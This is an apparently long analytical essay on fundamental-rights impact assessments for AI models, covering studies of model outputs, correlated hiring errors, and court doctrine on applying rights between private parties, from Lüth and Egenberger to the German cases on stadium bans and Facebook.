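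*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) combines a questionnaire with a matrix that gives each right a numeric score based on severity and probability, and applies the method to LoanLens, a lending use case. Scoring each right separately prevents low scores for some rights from hiding a severe infringement of another, and numeric scores make it easier to see whether a safeguard helped. However, the scores can't be more precise than the judgments they are based on.

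Rating infringements without numerical scores has drawbacks. If a developer halves the rate at which its model leaks addresses, the rating may stay at "medium", so the assessment won't show the improvement. Two assessors can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what counts as "high". The method also doesn't help a buyer choose between a product that is worse for privacy and one that is worse for expression. An assessor who objects to scores can still reduce the first two problems by recording the measured rate, the number of people affected and the reason for the level next to each rating.

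### Testing models against human rights standards

Impact assessments need evidence about how a model behaves. Raman and colleagues try to supply it in three stages, using similar factors. They choose a task in which a model could affect rights, measure the model's outputs, and then rate the risk to each right. Like Mantelero, they avoid a single overall score.

Their case study used political news about Donald Trump's false claim, made during a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers gave news articles about the claim to five models and asked for headlines, using 12 versions of the instructions. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since replaced all five. Of the headlines, 53.3% explicitly called the claim false, 28.2% discredited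 it indirectly and 18.5% did not correct it. Claude failed to correct the claim least often, in 13.8% of its headlines, and Llama most often, in 24.8%. But of the headlines in which Claude did not correct the claim, 72.8% referred to the group's ethnicity, the highest share for any model.

Raman and colleagues rated the risk to access to information as medium in severity, high in scope and medium in likelihood. For freedom of thought, they rated severity and likelihood as high and scope as medium. They considered both harms hard to repair, because many people see only the headline and never a later correction.

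The ratings are harder to defend than the percentages. The models significantly exaggerated an article's political slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%, yet the researchers gave freedom of thought the higher likelihood rating. They also counted headlines that drew attention to ethnicity, which were much more common, but whether such headlines interfere with anyone's freedom of thought is debatable. The category of uncorrected headlines is also broad. It includes "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy", which doesn't repeat the claim about pets.

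The researchers labeled all the headlines with a keyword method that matched human labels 78.6% of the time, so its error rate was about as high as the failure rate it was measuring. Mistakes in both directions partly cancel out in the total, but some of the smaller differences between models may not be real. The study also covers only one event, in English, in one country. Raman and colleagues accept this limit because they think a company should assess the particular use it plans. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can use these ratings to judge the same models in a hospital.

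The benchmark by Thais and colleagues, published in August 2026, instead measures whether a model can reason about human rights law. One scenario describes a poor settlement where the public taps often run dry and private wells charge several days' wages for unsafe water. The model has to identify what kind of failure this is, choose the relevant rule, rank several rules by importance and propose remedies.

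The researchers tested Alibaba's small open model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and the three proprietary models. Qwen scored 33.9% overall, compared with 57.7% for Gemini 3, the best model. Choosing the right rule was the easiest task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 77.4% of the time. Ranking the rules was much harder. Gemini had the best result, with 24.0% of its rankings correct, and Qwen got only 2.5% right, although the researchers set a strict standard for a correct ranking.

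Several of the tasks have weak answer keys. Some experts said that a situation could involve more than one kind of failure, so the researchers changed the question to ask which was most present. A model that chose another defensible answer was still marked wrong. Three of the nine scenarios have no expert ratings because too many experts dropped out. The scores for remedies are the least reliable. Two people rated 40 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores were only moderately correlated (0.42). When the researchers converted the scores into "correct" or "incorrect", agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then used those ratings to calibrate an automatic scorer, so a model's score for remedies is weak evidence that its proposals would help anyone.

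Even a perfect score would not show that a model respects rights. A model could explain discrimination law correctly and still rate an applicant lower because of their dialect, just as a model that answers privacy questions well may leak a secret when writing an email. The benchmark is more relevant to organizations that want a model to help with the legal analysis in an impact assessment. Given these results, a human rights lawyer would have to check that work closely.

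### What organizations assess in practice

Few organizations seem to do anything as systematic as Mantelero's method. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and deployers of systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of them assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, though some also checked for bias.

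EU law already requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and that assessment should consider other rights too. In his advice, Mantelero finds that organizations in practice give these other rights little attention and justify their decisions in data protection terms. For example, a company might carefully document how long it stores applicants' CVs but never check whether its hiring tool rejects older applicants more often.

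The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems applied, and many interviewees were still waiting for guidance. Some organizations have probably improved since then. The interviews also can't be used to estimate what share of all organizations neglect rights. But people who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk, and guidance alone may not resolve such disagreements.

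A form can make assessments more consistent without improving them. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organization ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing the assessment to a checklist is tempting and dangerous. For example, an employer whose recruiter spends four seconds on each rejection can still truthfully tick a box for "human oversight".

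*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with broad uses of AI, such as law enforcement, and dividing them into specific ones, such as facial recognition or evaluating evidence. The assessor then considers which legal duties and rights each specific use affects. The most capable general-purpose models need the most scenarios because they can be used in so many kinds of product. Developers cannot examine every scenario, so they have to start with uses that are common or could do serious harm.

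### From a small rate to a large number of people

Suppose a service has 159 million monthly users, and a fault reaches one user in 10,000 each month. The number of people affected is

159,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 15,900

a month. Over a year, the total depends on whether the fault keeps reaching the same people. If it does, 15,900 people have a recurring problem. If it reaches different people every month, the total is 190,800.

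A fault that affects 0.01% of users has about the lowest exposure possible when exposure is measured as a share. Using shares keeps a low head count from hiding harm to a small community, but it can make a problem in a huge service look trivial even when many people are affected. An assessor of a general-purpose model should report both the share and the number of people affected.

Whether the rate is per user or per answer also matters. If the fault affects one answer in 10,000 and each user gets 100 answers a month, a given user has just under a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) of encountering it at least once in a month, assuming the faults occur independently. That is about 1.6 million people. If a developer doesn't say which rate it is reporting, estimates of the number of people affected could be off by a factor of about 100.

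Faults are rarely spread evenly. If all 15,900 affected people belong to a group of 159,000 who write in a particular dialect, the rate within that group is one in ten, even though the overall rate is still one in 10,000. An auditor therefore has to break down the results by group to find the problem.

Ordinary tests are often too small to detect such rare faults. If a developer tests 1,000 randomly chosen users and finds no fault, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. In this service, that would be 477,000 people. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault at least once, the developer would need to test about 30,000 users. It can test fewer if it knows which users the fault is likely to affect, such as those with rare names or dialects, but the result then no longer estimates the rate among all users.

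The number of users can also understate the number of people affected. One recruiter is one user but may screen 400 applicants in a month. But many of the 15,900 people may notice a wrong answer and ignore it. The calculation gives the number of people a fault reaches, and the assessor still has to find out how the fault affects them.

### When many employers rely on one model

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each wrongly rejects them with a probability of 0.2. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject the person is

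0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use one model that repeats its decision, the chance is 0.2, or one in five. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, and the person can expect two wrongful rejections on average. An audit of any single employer would find no difference.

Real labor markets fall in between, so the table also includes two intermediate cases. In one, the ten employers use three different models whose errors are independent. In the other, the employers all react the same way to one applicant in ten, perhaps because of something unusual in the CV, and decide independently about the others.

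| How the ten employers decide | Wrongly rejected by at least one | Wrongly rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89% | 1 in 10 million |
| Same reaction to one applicant in ten | 82% | 1 in 50 |
| Three models with independent errors | 49% | 1 in 125 |
| One model that repeats its decision | 20% | 1 in 5 |

When employers share a model, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but those who are get rejected everywhere. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can easily apply to another, while someone rejected by all ten may not find work in their field at all. Even a small amount of shared behavior matters. If the ten employers share a single decision on one applicant in ten and decide independently on the rest, an applicant is nearly 200,000 times as likely to be rejected by all of them as if every decision were independent.

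Both extremes rest on unrealistic assumptions. Human recruiters share prejudices and often distrust the same gaps in a CV, so their errors aren't independent. Employers that use the same model give it different job descriptions, prompts and cutoffs, and the model may not give the same answer twice. When employers rank applicants, a rejection also depends on who else applied.

Using models from different companies helps less than the three-model row suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar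 errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Some of this correlation is less worrying than it sounds. A wrong option may tempt people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key would mark every accurate model wrong on the same question. Hiring also differs from exams because employers often disagree about who deserves an interview, whereas exam questions have agreed answers. The 60% figure therefore can't replace the 0.2 or the independence assumption in the hiring example, but it is a reason not to assume by default that models are independent.

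*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined text, image and speech systems on 11 datasets and repeatedly found people whom every system misclassified. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. For skin images, analyzing the models together also revealed racial disparities that were absent from human predictions. These systems were much older and narrower than today's general-purpose models, but the results show that better average accuracy doesn't necessarily help the people who are worst off.

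How an integrator adapts a model may also affect which people it fails. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person* that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same individuals more often. The results for sharing a general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted it. Two employers using the same underlying model may therefore reject different people, but testing is needed to confirm it.

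An auditor could test whether employers' products reject the same qualified candidates by sending one set of realistic CVs through several of them and counting the qualified candidates that all of them reject. Comparing that count with the number expected if the decisions were independent would show how much the errors overlap. Repeating each application would help separate consistent rejections from random ones. A single employer can't run this test with its own records. In its impact assessment, it could in good faith rate a wrongful rejection as easy to overcome because it assumes that the applicant can go elsewhere.

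## How courts apply fundamental rights between private parties

Whether a wrongly rejected person can take anyone to court depends on whether a country's courts give the fundamental right at stake direct or indirect effect between private parties, or hold the state to its positive obligations. An impact assessment doesn't settle this, even if it rates the rejection as very serious.

### Indirect effect: Lüth

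In 1950 Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. The new film's producer and distributor obtained a court order forbidding Lüth to urge cinemas or the public to avoid it. The Hamburg court relied on section 826 of the German Civil Code, which makes people liable if they intentionally harm someone in a way that offends good morals. Lüth complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the order infringed his freedom of expression, although his opponents were two private companies.

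Indirect effect originates in the Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958), known as the *Lüth* judgment. The court accepted that basic rights mainly protect citizens against the state, but held that the constitution also sets up an "objective system of values" that applies to all law, including private law. These values enter private law through broad provisions such as section 826, because a judge has to consult society's values to decide what offends good morals. Since judges are public officials, a judge who ignores the influence of basic rights on such a provision violates the constitution. Lüth could therefore challenge the Hamburg judgment as an act of the state.

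The court also held that section 826 does not automatically override freedom of expression. Judges must interpret a law that limits speech in light of the importance of speech to democracy, then weigh the interests on both sides. A call for a boycott does not necessarily offend good morals, so the court overturned the order and sent the case back to Hamburg.

The film companies never owed Lüth a constitutional duty, and the dispute remained one of private law. The court declined to follow the Federal Labour Court and its president, Hans Carl Nipperdey, who thought people could invoke basic rights directly against each other. It also limited its own role to checking whether lower courts had recognized the influence of basic rights, leaving other legal errors to the ordinary courts. According to Stein's *Lüth and Elfes*, courts in other countries have widely used this reasoning. It works only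 if private law contains a rule that the court can interpret. Most legal systems have such rules, like good faith in contracts or reasonable care in tort, but a judge can't use them to rewrite a clear statute.

### Direct effect: from Defrenne to Bauer

Gabrielle Defrenne was a flight attendant for the Belgian airline Sabena, which paid her less than male cabin stewards for identical work. Article 119 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community required each member state to ensure equal pay. A Belgian court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether Defrenne could rely on that article against her employer. The British and Irish governments argued that she could not, because the treaty addressed states. The British added that employers would be paying for their governments' failure to legislate, and Ireland warned that immediate equal pay would raise wage bills in manufacturing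 by an average of 5%.

In *Judgment of the Court, Defrenne/Sabena, Case 43/75* (1976), the CJEU ruled in Defrenne's favor. It reasoned that an article addressed to states can still give rights to individuals, and that this one also covered contracts between private parties because it was mandatory. In response to the warnings about cost, the court barred claims for pay periods before the judgment, except from workers who had already taken legal action. Defrenne was one of them, and a Brussels court awarded her 12,716 Belgian francs in back pay, according to CVCE, an archive on European integration.

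The same question arose when the EU Charter became binding in 2009, because Article 51 addresses the EU's institutions and the member states but does not mention private parties. The CJEU answers this question separately for each right. A person can rely on a Charter right against another private party if the right is mandatory and unconditional, meaning it gives them a definite claim without further legislation.

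In *Association de médiation sociale* (*AMS*, 2014), the court refused to apply a Charter right against a private employer because the right did not meet the second condition. A French association disputed a union's appointment of a staff representative, saying it had too few employees to need one. French law let the association exclude workers on certain subsidized contracts from the count. This conflicted with an EU directive, but a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer, so the union needed the Charter. Article 27 guarantees workers information and consultation "in the cases and under the conditions" that EU and national law provide. The court held that legislation must express such a right more specifically before anyone can rely on it against an employer. As Peers (2014) explains, the union could not rely on Article 27 combined with the directive either.

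The ban on religious discrimination passed the test in *Egenberger* (2018). In 2012 Vera Egenberger applied to the Diakonie, a Protestant welfare organization, for a temporary post preparing a report on Germany's compliance with the UN convention against racial discrimination (McCrea, 2018, *Salvation outside the church*). The advertisement limited the post to Protestant Christians. Egenberger belonged to no denomination, and the Diakonie rejected her. German equality law appeared to let a church employer require membership based on its own view of itself, whatever the job involved.

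The CJEU (2018) held that the ban in Article 21 of the Charter is "sufficient in itself" to give people a right they can rely on against each other in areas that EU law covers. German courts first had to try to interpret the national statute in line with the EU directive on equal treatment at work. If they couldn't, they had to disapply the conflicting provision, which means deciding the case as if it did not exist. The Diakonie had rights too, including the church's autonomy, but the CJEU held that a claimant can rely on a right even though a court may have to balance it against competing rights and check proportionality.

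*Bauer*, decided seven months later, involved the widows of two German workers who had died with unused paid leave. The widows asked the employers to pay for that leave, but under German law the claim had ended with the worker's death. One of the employers was a private business. The CJEU held that the right to paid leave in Article 31(2) is mandatory and unconditional, so the business could not rely on the German rule. Bukaiova (2020) notes that the court recognized for the first time that Article 51 does not prevent Charter provisions from binding individuals. *AMS* also concerned workers' social rights, but the result was different because Article 27, unlike Article 31(2), refers to national laws and practices.

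Despite these victories, direct effect remains narrow. Verfassungsblog's *Double-Layered Horizontal Effect* (2026), by Leander Hasubek, lists only three Charter rights for which the CJEU has recognized it: non-discrimination, paid leave and an effective remedy in court. Privacy, data protection and expression are not on the list. The court uses those rights mainly to interpret EU legislation, as it did with the search-engine rules in *Google Spain*. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the Charter also applies only when another rule of EU law covers the case. In practice, the claimants have used direct effect to overcome a national law that failed to implement a directive, and Mast and Ollig (2023), in *The Lazy Legislature*, describe it as a supplement to such legislation.

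A claimant who establishes direct effect may still lose the case. After the CJEU's ruling, Germany's Federal Labour Court disapplied the national provision and ruled for Egenberger. The Diakonie then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which in September 2025 accepted the disapplication but held that the labor court had given the church's self-determination too little weight. The CJEU has kept its own approach. In March 2026, it held that a Catholic pregnancy counseling service could not dismiss an employee solely for leaving the Church unless membership was genuinely necessary for the job, according to Hahn's *The EUCJ Ruling in Katholische Schwangerschaftsberatung v. JB* (2026).

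### Positive obligations: suing the state

Nobody can sue a company or another person in the European Court of Human Rights, so a claimant harmed by one has to argue that the state failed to protect them.

In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), the European Court of Human Rights held that respect for private life can require a state to act even in relations between individuals. Y was a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability who lived in a private home for children with disabilities, where a relative of the home's director sexually assaulted her. Dutch law required victims aged 16 or over to file the criminal complaint themselves, which Y was unable to do, and it did not accept her father's complaint instead. The government argued that she could still sue the man for damages, but the court held that only the criminal law gave enough protection against an assault this serious. The Netherlands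 had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because its legislation did not give Y that protection.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the law existed but the national courts had applied it badly. Bărbulescu's employer, a private company, had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week and dismissed him for breaking the ban. The transcript included intimate messages to his fiancée and his brother. Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The Grand Chamber found a violation by 11 votes to 6, because those courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, why it needed to read the content of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

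The employer was not a party to the Strasbourg case and paid nothing, and Bărbulescu received only his legal costs. But national courts in all the Convention's member states must now ask these questions when an employer monitors its staff, so the judgment affects companies that have never dealt with the Strasbourg court.

*Appleby v. the United Kingdom* (2003) shows a limit of this protection. Mary Appleby and other residents of Washington, a town in northeast England, wanted to use a shopping mall to collect signatures against a plan to build on a local playing field. The mall formed most of the town center, but a private company owned it, and the manager refused permission. The court found no violation by 6 votes to 1. It reasoned that freedom of expression does not give people a right to choose any private property as their forum, and that the campaigners could still go door to door, use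 the old town center or write to the press. The court added that the state might have to intervene if an owner's ban prevented any effective exercise of the right, for example in a town entirely controlled by a private body.

### South Africa, India and the United States

Section 8(2) of South Africa's 1996 constitution expressly binds private people and companies to a right "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. A court that applies a right this way must use or develop the common law to give effect to it, unless legislation already does so.

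In *Khumalo v. Holomisa* (2002), a politician sued a newspaper for defamation, and the newspaper argued that freedom of expression required him to prove that its story was false. The Constitutional Court agreed that the right applied directly between them, given its importance and how easily private parties can threaten it. But the court did not require him to prove falsity, because the common law already struck a fair balance by protecting reasonable publication. The nature of the duty mattered more in *Juma Musjid* (2011), where a private trust wanted to evict a public school from its land. The court held that the trust had no duty to provide education but did have a duty not to impair the pupils' right to it. In its own test, by contrast, the CJEU looks mainly at the wording of the right and hardly at who would bear the duty.

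India's Supreme Court went further in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023). After a gang rape in 2016, a state minister called the case a political conspiracy, and the victims' family went to court. The judges held, by four votes to one, that people can enforce their rights under Articles 19 and 21 of the constitution against private parties as well as the state. These rights include free speech, life and personal liberty. The majority gave no test for deciding which private parties owe which duties. Justice Nagarathna dissented on this point because she thought such claims generally belong under ordinary law, except when a private person unlawfully detains someone.

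American courts start from the opposite rule, the state action doctrine, under which most constitutional rights bind only government and those acting for it. *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) is the classic exception. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature in Chickasaw, a town wholly owned by a shipbuilding company, which also paid the local policeman. Alabama convicted her of trespass for refusing to leave. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the town worked like any other, so its owner could not suspend free speech there.

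The court has since kept this exception narrow. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private nonprofit ran public-access television channels that New York City had assigned to it. The nonprofit suspended two producers after showing their film, which criticized the nonprofit. The producers sued under the First Amendment and lost by five votes to four. The majority held that a private body performing a public function counts as a state actor only if governments have traditionally and exclusively performed that function, and that hosting other people's speech does not qualify. The dissenting judges thought the nonprofit was a state actor because it had agreed to run the channels on the city's behalf. The other main ways to establish state action are to show that the government compelled the private party's conduct or acted jointly with it.

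The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum argued in 2003 that the American system is less different from the others than this doctrine suggests. The US Constitution governs all law, including the private law that people invoke against each other. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued a newspaper for defamation over an advertisement with factual errors. The First Amendment bound Alabama's defamation law, though not the official as a litigant, so the Supreme Court changed what he had to prove. Gardbaum places most countries between the extremes of rights that bind only the state and rights that bind everyone. In his view, the more important difference is how fully private law must comply with constitutional rights.

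Gardbaum's argument helps most when someone uses the law to restrict another person, as in *Sullivan* or *Lüth*. It helps much less when a company harms someone in a way no law forbids, because there is no law to challenge. American statutes fill some of these gaps, especially in employment discrimination.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, separate the state's duty to protect rights from the company's responsibility to respect them, and add access to remedies for victims. John Ruggie, the UN special representative, wrote them after an earlier UN draft that would have placed treaty-like duties on companies failed to win governments' support. He chose the word "responsibility" deliberately, to describe what society expects of every business, wherever it operates. This responsibility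 is not itself a treaty obligation.

A company's responsibility depends on how it is involved in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop the harm and help repair it. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution, help repair the damage and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm. If the harm is only linked to its products through a business relationship, the company should use its influence on the business that caused it, but the Guiding Principles do not require it to provide the remedy itself. To know which applies, a company needs human rights due diligence, which means assessing its actual and potential effects on people, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it.

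A court may use the Guiding Principles to decide what reasonable care requires, even though they are not legally binding. In *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2021), a Dutch court relied partly on them when it interpreted the unwritten duty of care in tort law and ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 because it could not derive a specific percentage for one company, but it agreed that human rights help determine what care a company owes. Milieudefensie, an environmental group, took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Legislatures can also turn parts of the Guiding Principles into law. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to plan for and prevent serious human rights abuses.

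### Whether the route matters

In *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy argued that the different ways of applying fundamental rights between private parties can all reach the same result. In Lüth's case, one could say that the Hamburg court should have interpreted section 826 in light of free speech, that Lüth had a right against the film companies that they not silence him, or that he had a right against the state that its courts not do so. Under each description, a judge has to weigh Lüth's freedom to speak against the companies' economic interests, and the choice of description does not determine which weighs more.

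Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in its 2025 *Egenberger* decision. The German ban on religious discrimination has only indirect effect between private parties, while the Charter's has direct effect. The court held that this difference doesn't matter as long as the level of protection is the same. Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025), by Mattias Wendel and Sarah Geiger, questions whether that is true.

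Using the facts of *Bărbulescu*, the table shows how a worker in each system might challenge a private employer that read their personal messages.

| Legal order | What the worker could rely on | Who the defendant is |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Labor and tort law, interpreted in light of constitutional personality rights | The employer |
| EU law | The GDPR, interpreted in light of Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter | The employer |
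| European Convention | Article 8, after national courts have rejected the claim | The state |
| South Africa | The constitutional right to privacy, usually through a statute or the common law | The employer |
| India | Privacy as part of Article 21, following *Kaushal Kishor* | The employer |
| United States | A statute or a privacy tort; the Fourth Amendment only against a public employer | The employer |

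The worker has some argument in every system, and a judge who took privacy equally seriously in each could often reach the same result, which supports Alexy's claim of equivalence. But the remedies may differ, and in Strasbourg the employer doesn't have to pay even if the worker wins. The equivalence is weakest in the United States, where a private employee would have no constitutional argument to fall back on if statutes and tort law didn't cover the case.

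The route can also determine who pays for a discriminatory law. *Cresco* (2019) concerned an Austrian statute that made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of certain churches. An employee who belonged to none of them sued his private employer for the same benefit. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the CJEU, argued that the state should bear the cost because it had written the discriminatory law and the employer had merely followed it. The CJEU nonetheless required the employer to give its other workers the same benefit until Austria changed the statute.

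Frantziou (2020) argues in *The Horizontal Effect of the Charter* that *Cresco* illustrates a wider problem with the EU's approach. The direct effect test depends on how the Charter words the right, not on who the defendant is. A multinational, a small employer and a private individual can therefore all have the same duty as a member state, whatever the reasons for their conduct. Rights that fail the test also get little protection. After *AMS*, the union could in theory seek damages from the French state, but it could hardly have put a monetary value on not being consulted.

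Frantziou proposes treating horizontal effect as a structural principle of EU law with direct, indirect and state-mediated forms. A court would first decide whether the right matters in the private dispute. It would then decide separately who should repair the harm, considering the type of relationship, the defendant's power and the parties' legitimate expectations. If a company had discriminated on its own initiative, direct effect might be suitable. If it had followed a discriminatory statute, as in *Cresco*, the state might have to provide the remedy. Rights that depend on further legislation could still influence how courts interpret other laws.

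This account also gives reason to doubt that the routes are interchangeable in practice. Frantziou contrasts *Egenberger* with *Achbita* (2017), in which a Belgian company dismissed a receptionist for wearing a headscarf. The CJEU decided *Achbita* by interpreting the directive on equal treatment at work and gave considerable weight to the company's freedom to conduct its business. Protection against religious discrimination was stronger in *Egenberger*, where the court used direct effect. The comparison is imperfect because the employer in *Egenberger* wanted staff to share its religion, while the employer in *Achbita* wanted them not to display theirs. Alexy could also reply that the court simply weighed the interests differently in the two cases. But the inconsistency is easier to miss when courts treat the two routes as separate subjects.

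### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to applying rights between private parties is that it threatens private autonomy. A government has to justify treating people differently, but people don't normally have to explain whom they befriend, employ in their home or invite to dinner. If every right bound everyone, judges could examine all these choices. Defenders answer that autonomy is itself one of the interests a court must weigh, and in *Appleby* it prevailed even though a company owned most of a town center. They also argue that leaving private relations alone mainly protects the autonomy of the stronger party. Bărbulescu, for example, could not realistically negotiate over his employer's monitoring. This reply is convincing when the defendant is a large company, but less so when the defendant is a private individual and the court's test ignores who the defendant is.

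Horizontal effect can also make the law hard to predict. In *Mangold* (2005), before the Charter was binding, the CJEU held that a ban on age discrimination was a general principle of EU law and overrode a German statute on fixed-term contracts. Judge Landau, dissenting in a later German case, objected that only two of the then 15 member states had such a ban in their constitutions. In 2016 Denmark's Supreme Court refused to follow the CJEU in a similar dispute and let a private employer rely on a clear Danish statute.

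The CJEU has reduced this uncertainty by telling national courts to try interpretation first and by stating a recognizable test for direct effect. It can also limit a ruling to future claims, as it did in *Defrenne*. Employers that have to pay because of a defective statute may be able to recover the money from the state, though Frantziou notes that their chances vary greatly by country. The law on non-discrimination at work is now fairly settled, but a company facing a claim based on a Charter right that the CJEU has not yet tested still has to guess whether that right binds it.

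A third objection is that horizontal effect gives judges power that should belong to legislatures. The German constitutional scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde criticized *Lüth* because a "system of values" does not settle whether liberty or equality should come first, so judges rank them themselves. Schäfer, in *Privatrechtskonforme Auslegung der Grundrechte* (2026), adds that the Constitutional Court is a political institution that looks for a social consensus in the public interest, when in a private case it should balance the two parties' interests. Konrad Hesse, a former judge of that court whom Mast and Ollig quote, thought that translating fundamental rights into detailed private law was the legislature's job.

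The usual reply is that private law already required such judgments. Long before *Lüth*, judges applying section 826 had to decide what offends good morals, and the constitution at least gives them a public source for the answer. Legislatures also keep much of their influence. In *Egenberger*, the CJEU told national courts to take into account the balance EU lawmakers had struck in the directive. But this reply is weaker where lawmakers have said nothing, as with many new technologies, because judges have no legislative balance to follow.

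Letting judges apply fundamental rights between private parties, known as horizontal effect, does not always help the weaker party. Frantziou recalls that Irish courts first used horizontal effect to protect a worker's choice not to join a union, and later to impose duties on vulnerable women toward the unborn. In *Viking* (2007), the CJEU let a shipping company rely on its freedom of establishment against a union's industrial action. How horizontal effect works in practice therefore depends heavily on which rights the courts put first.

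### Questions to ask in any legal order

Someone assessing a claim in an unfamiliar country can ask these questions in order:

1. **Does a statute already cover the conduct?** If so, the claimant should usually start there and use the fundamental right to interpret it.
2. **What do the constitution and the courts say about private parties?** A text that mentions only the state may not settle the matter, so the case law has to be checked for the particular right.
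3. **Is the right definite enough to apply without further legislation, and does the duty suit this defendant?** A duty not to interfere is easier to impose on a company than a duty to provide something.
4. **Is there an open rule of private law?** Good faith, reasonable care and good morals are common examples.
5. **Was the defendant acting for the state?** A government contract or license alone may not be enough.
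6. **Did the state fail to protect the claimant?** The failure may lie in its legislation, in how its courts handled the case or in how its authorities enforced the law.
7. **Which rights can the defendant invoke?** Companies may rely on property, expression or the freedom to conduct a business.
8. **What would the claimant actually get, and from whom?** A judgment against the state may change the law years later without making the company correct a record, reconsider an application or pay anything.

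## Whether those doctrines bind the developer of a general-purpose model

The closest precedents concern a football stadium, a social network and a search engine. None involved an AI model, so the first step is to identify the facts that persuaded the courts that a private company had obligations to the person it had excluded or exposed.

### Stadiums, social networks and search engines

In 2006 a 16-year-old Bayern Munich fan attended an away match in Duisburg that ended in violence. The police detained about 50 people, including him, to establish their identities. The Duisburg club then banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. Prosecutors dropped the case because any guilt would have been minor, but the club kept the ban without hearing his side.

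The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) rejected the fan's complaint but set rules for such bans. Private parties can normally choose whom they deal with, and the constitution does not require them to treat everyone equally. But a club that opens its matches to a large audience cannot exclude one person without a factual reason if the exclusion considerably affects that person's social life. The club must make a reasonable effort to establish the facts, normally hear the person first, and give reasons on request. A well-founded fear of future trouble is enough to justify a ban, even without proof of a crime. The fan could complain only that he was treated unequally compared with the people the club let in, because he could not rely on a general freedom to attend matches.

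A year later, a far-right party called Der III. Weg asked the same court to intervene after Facebook classified an article about asylum seekers as hate speech, restricted the party's posting for 30 days and then disabled its profile. The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) ordered Facebook to restore access at least until the European elections, which were days away. It noted Facebook's considerable market power and its more than 30 million monthly users in Germany. However, the court only weighed the harm of wrongly refusing temporary access against the harm of wrongly granting it, and left open whether a social network has to treat its users equally.

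The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, went further in July 2021. Facebook had deleted two users' hostile comments about immigrants and temporarily blocked their accounts. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021), the court used a Civil Code provision that invalidates unreasonable standard terms to balance the users' freedom of expression against the company's freedom to run its business. Facebook could ban more speech than the criminal law does, but its terms had to promise that it would tell users about a deletion, warn them before blocking an account, give reasons and reconsider after hearing their reply. Because the terms did not promise this, Facebook had to restore the posts. Its lawyer said that having to hear users beforehand was "completely impractical".

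A 2022 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, quotes the court's reasoning. The court said that Facebook dominated its market, that switching to another network was hard, and that for some people access largely determined whether they could take part in social life. It still refused to bind Facebook as strictly as the state. It reasoned that Facebook offers an important way to communicate on the internet but, unlike the old postal monopoly, does not control access to the means of communication themselves.

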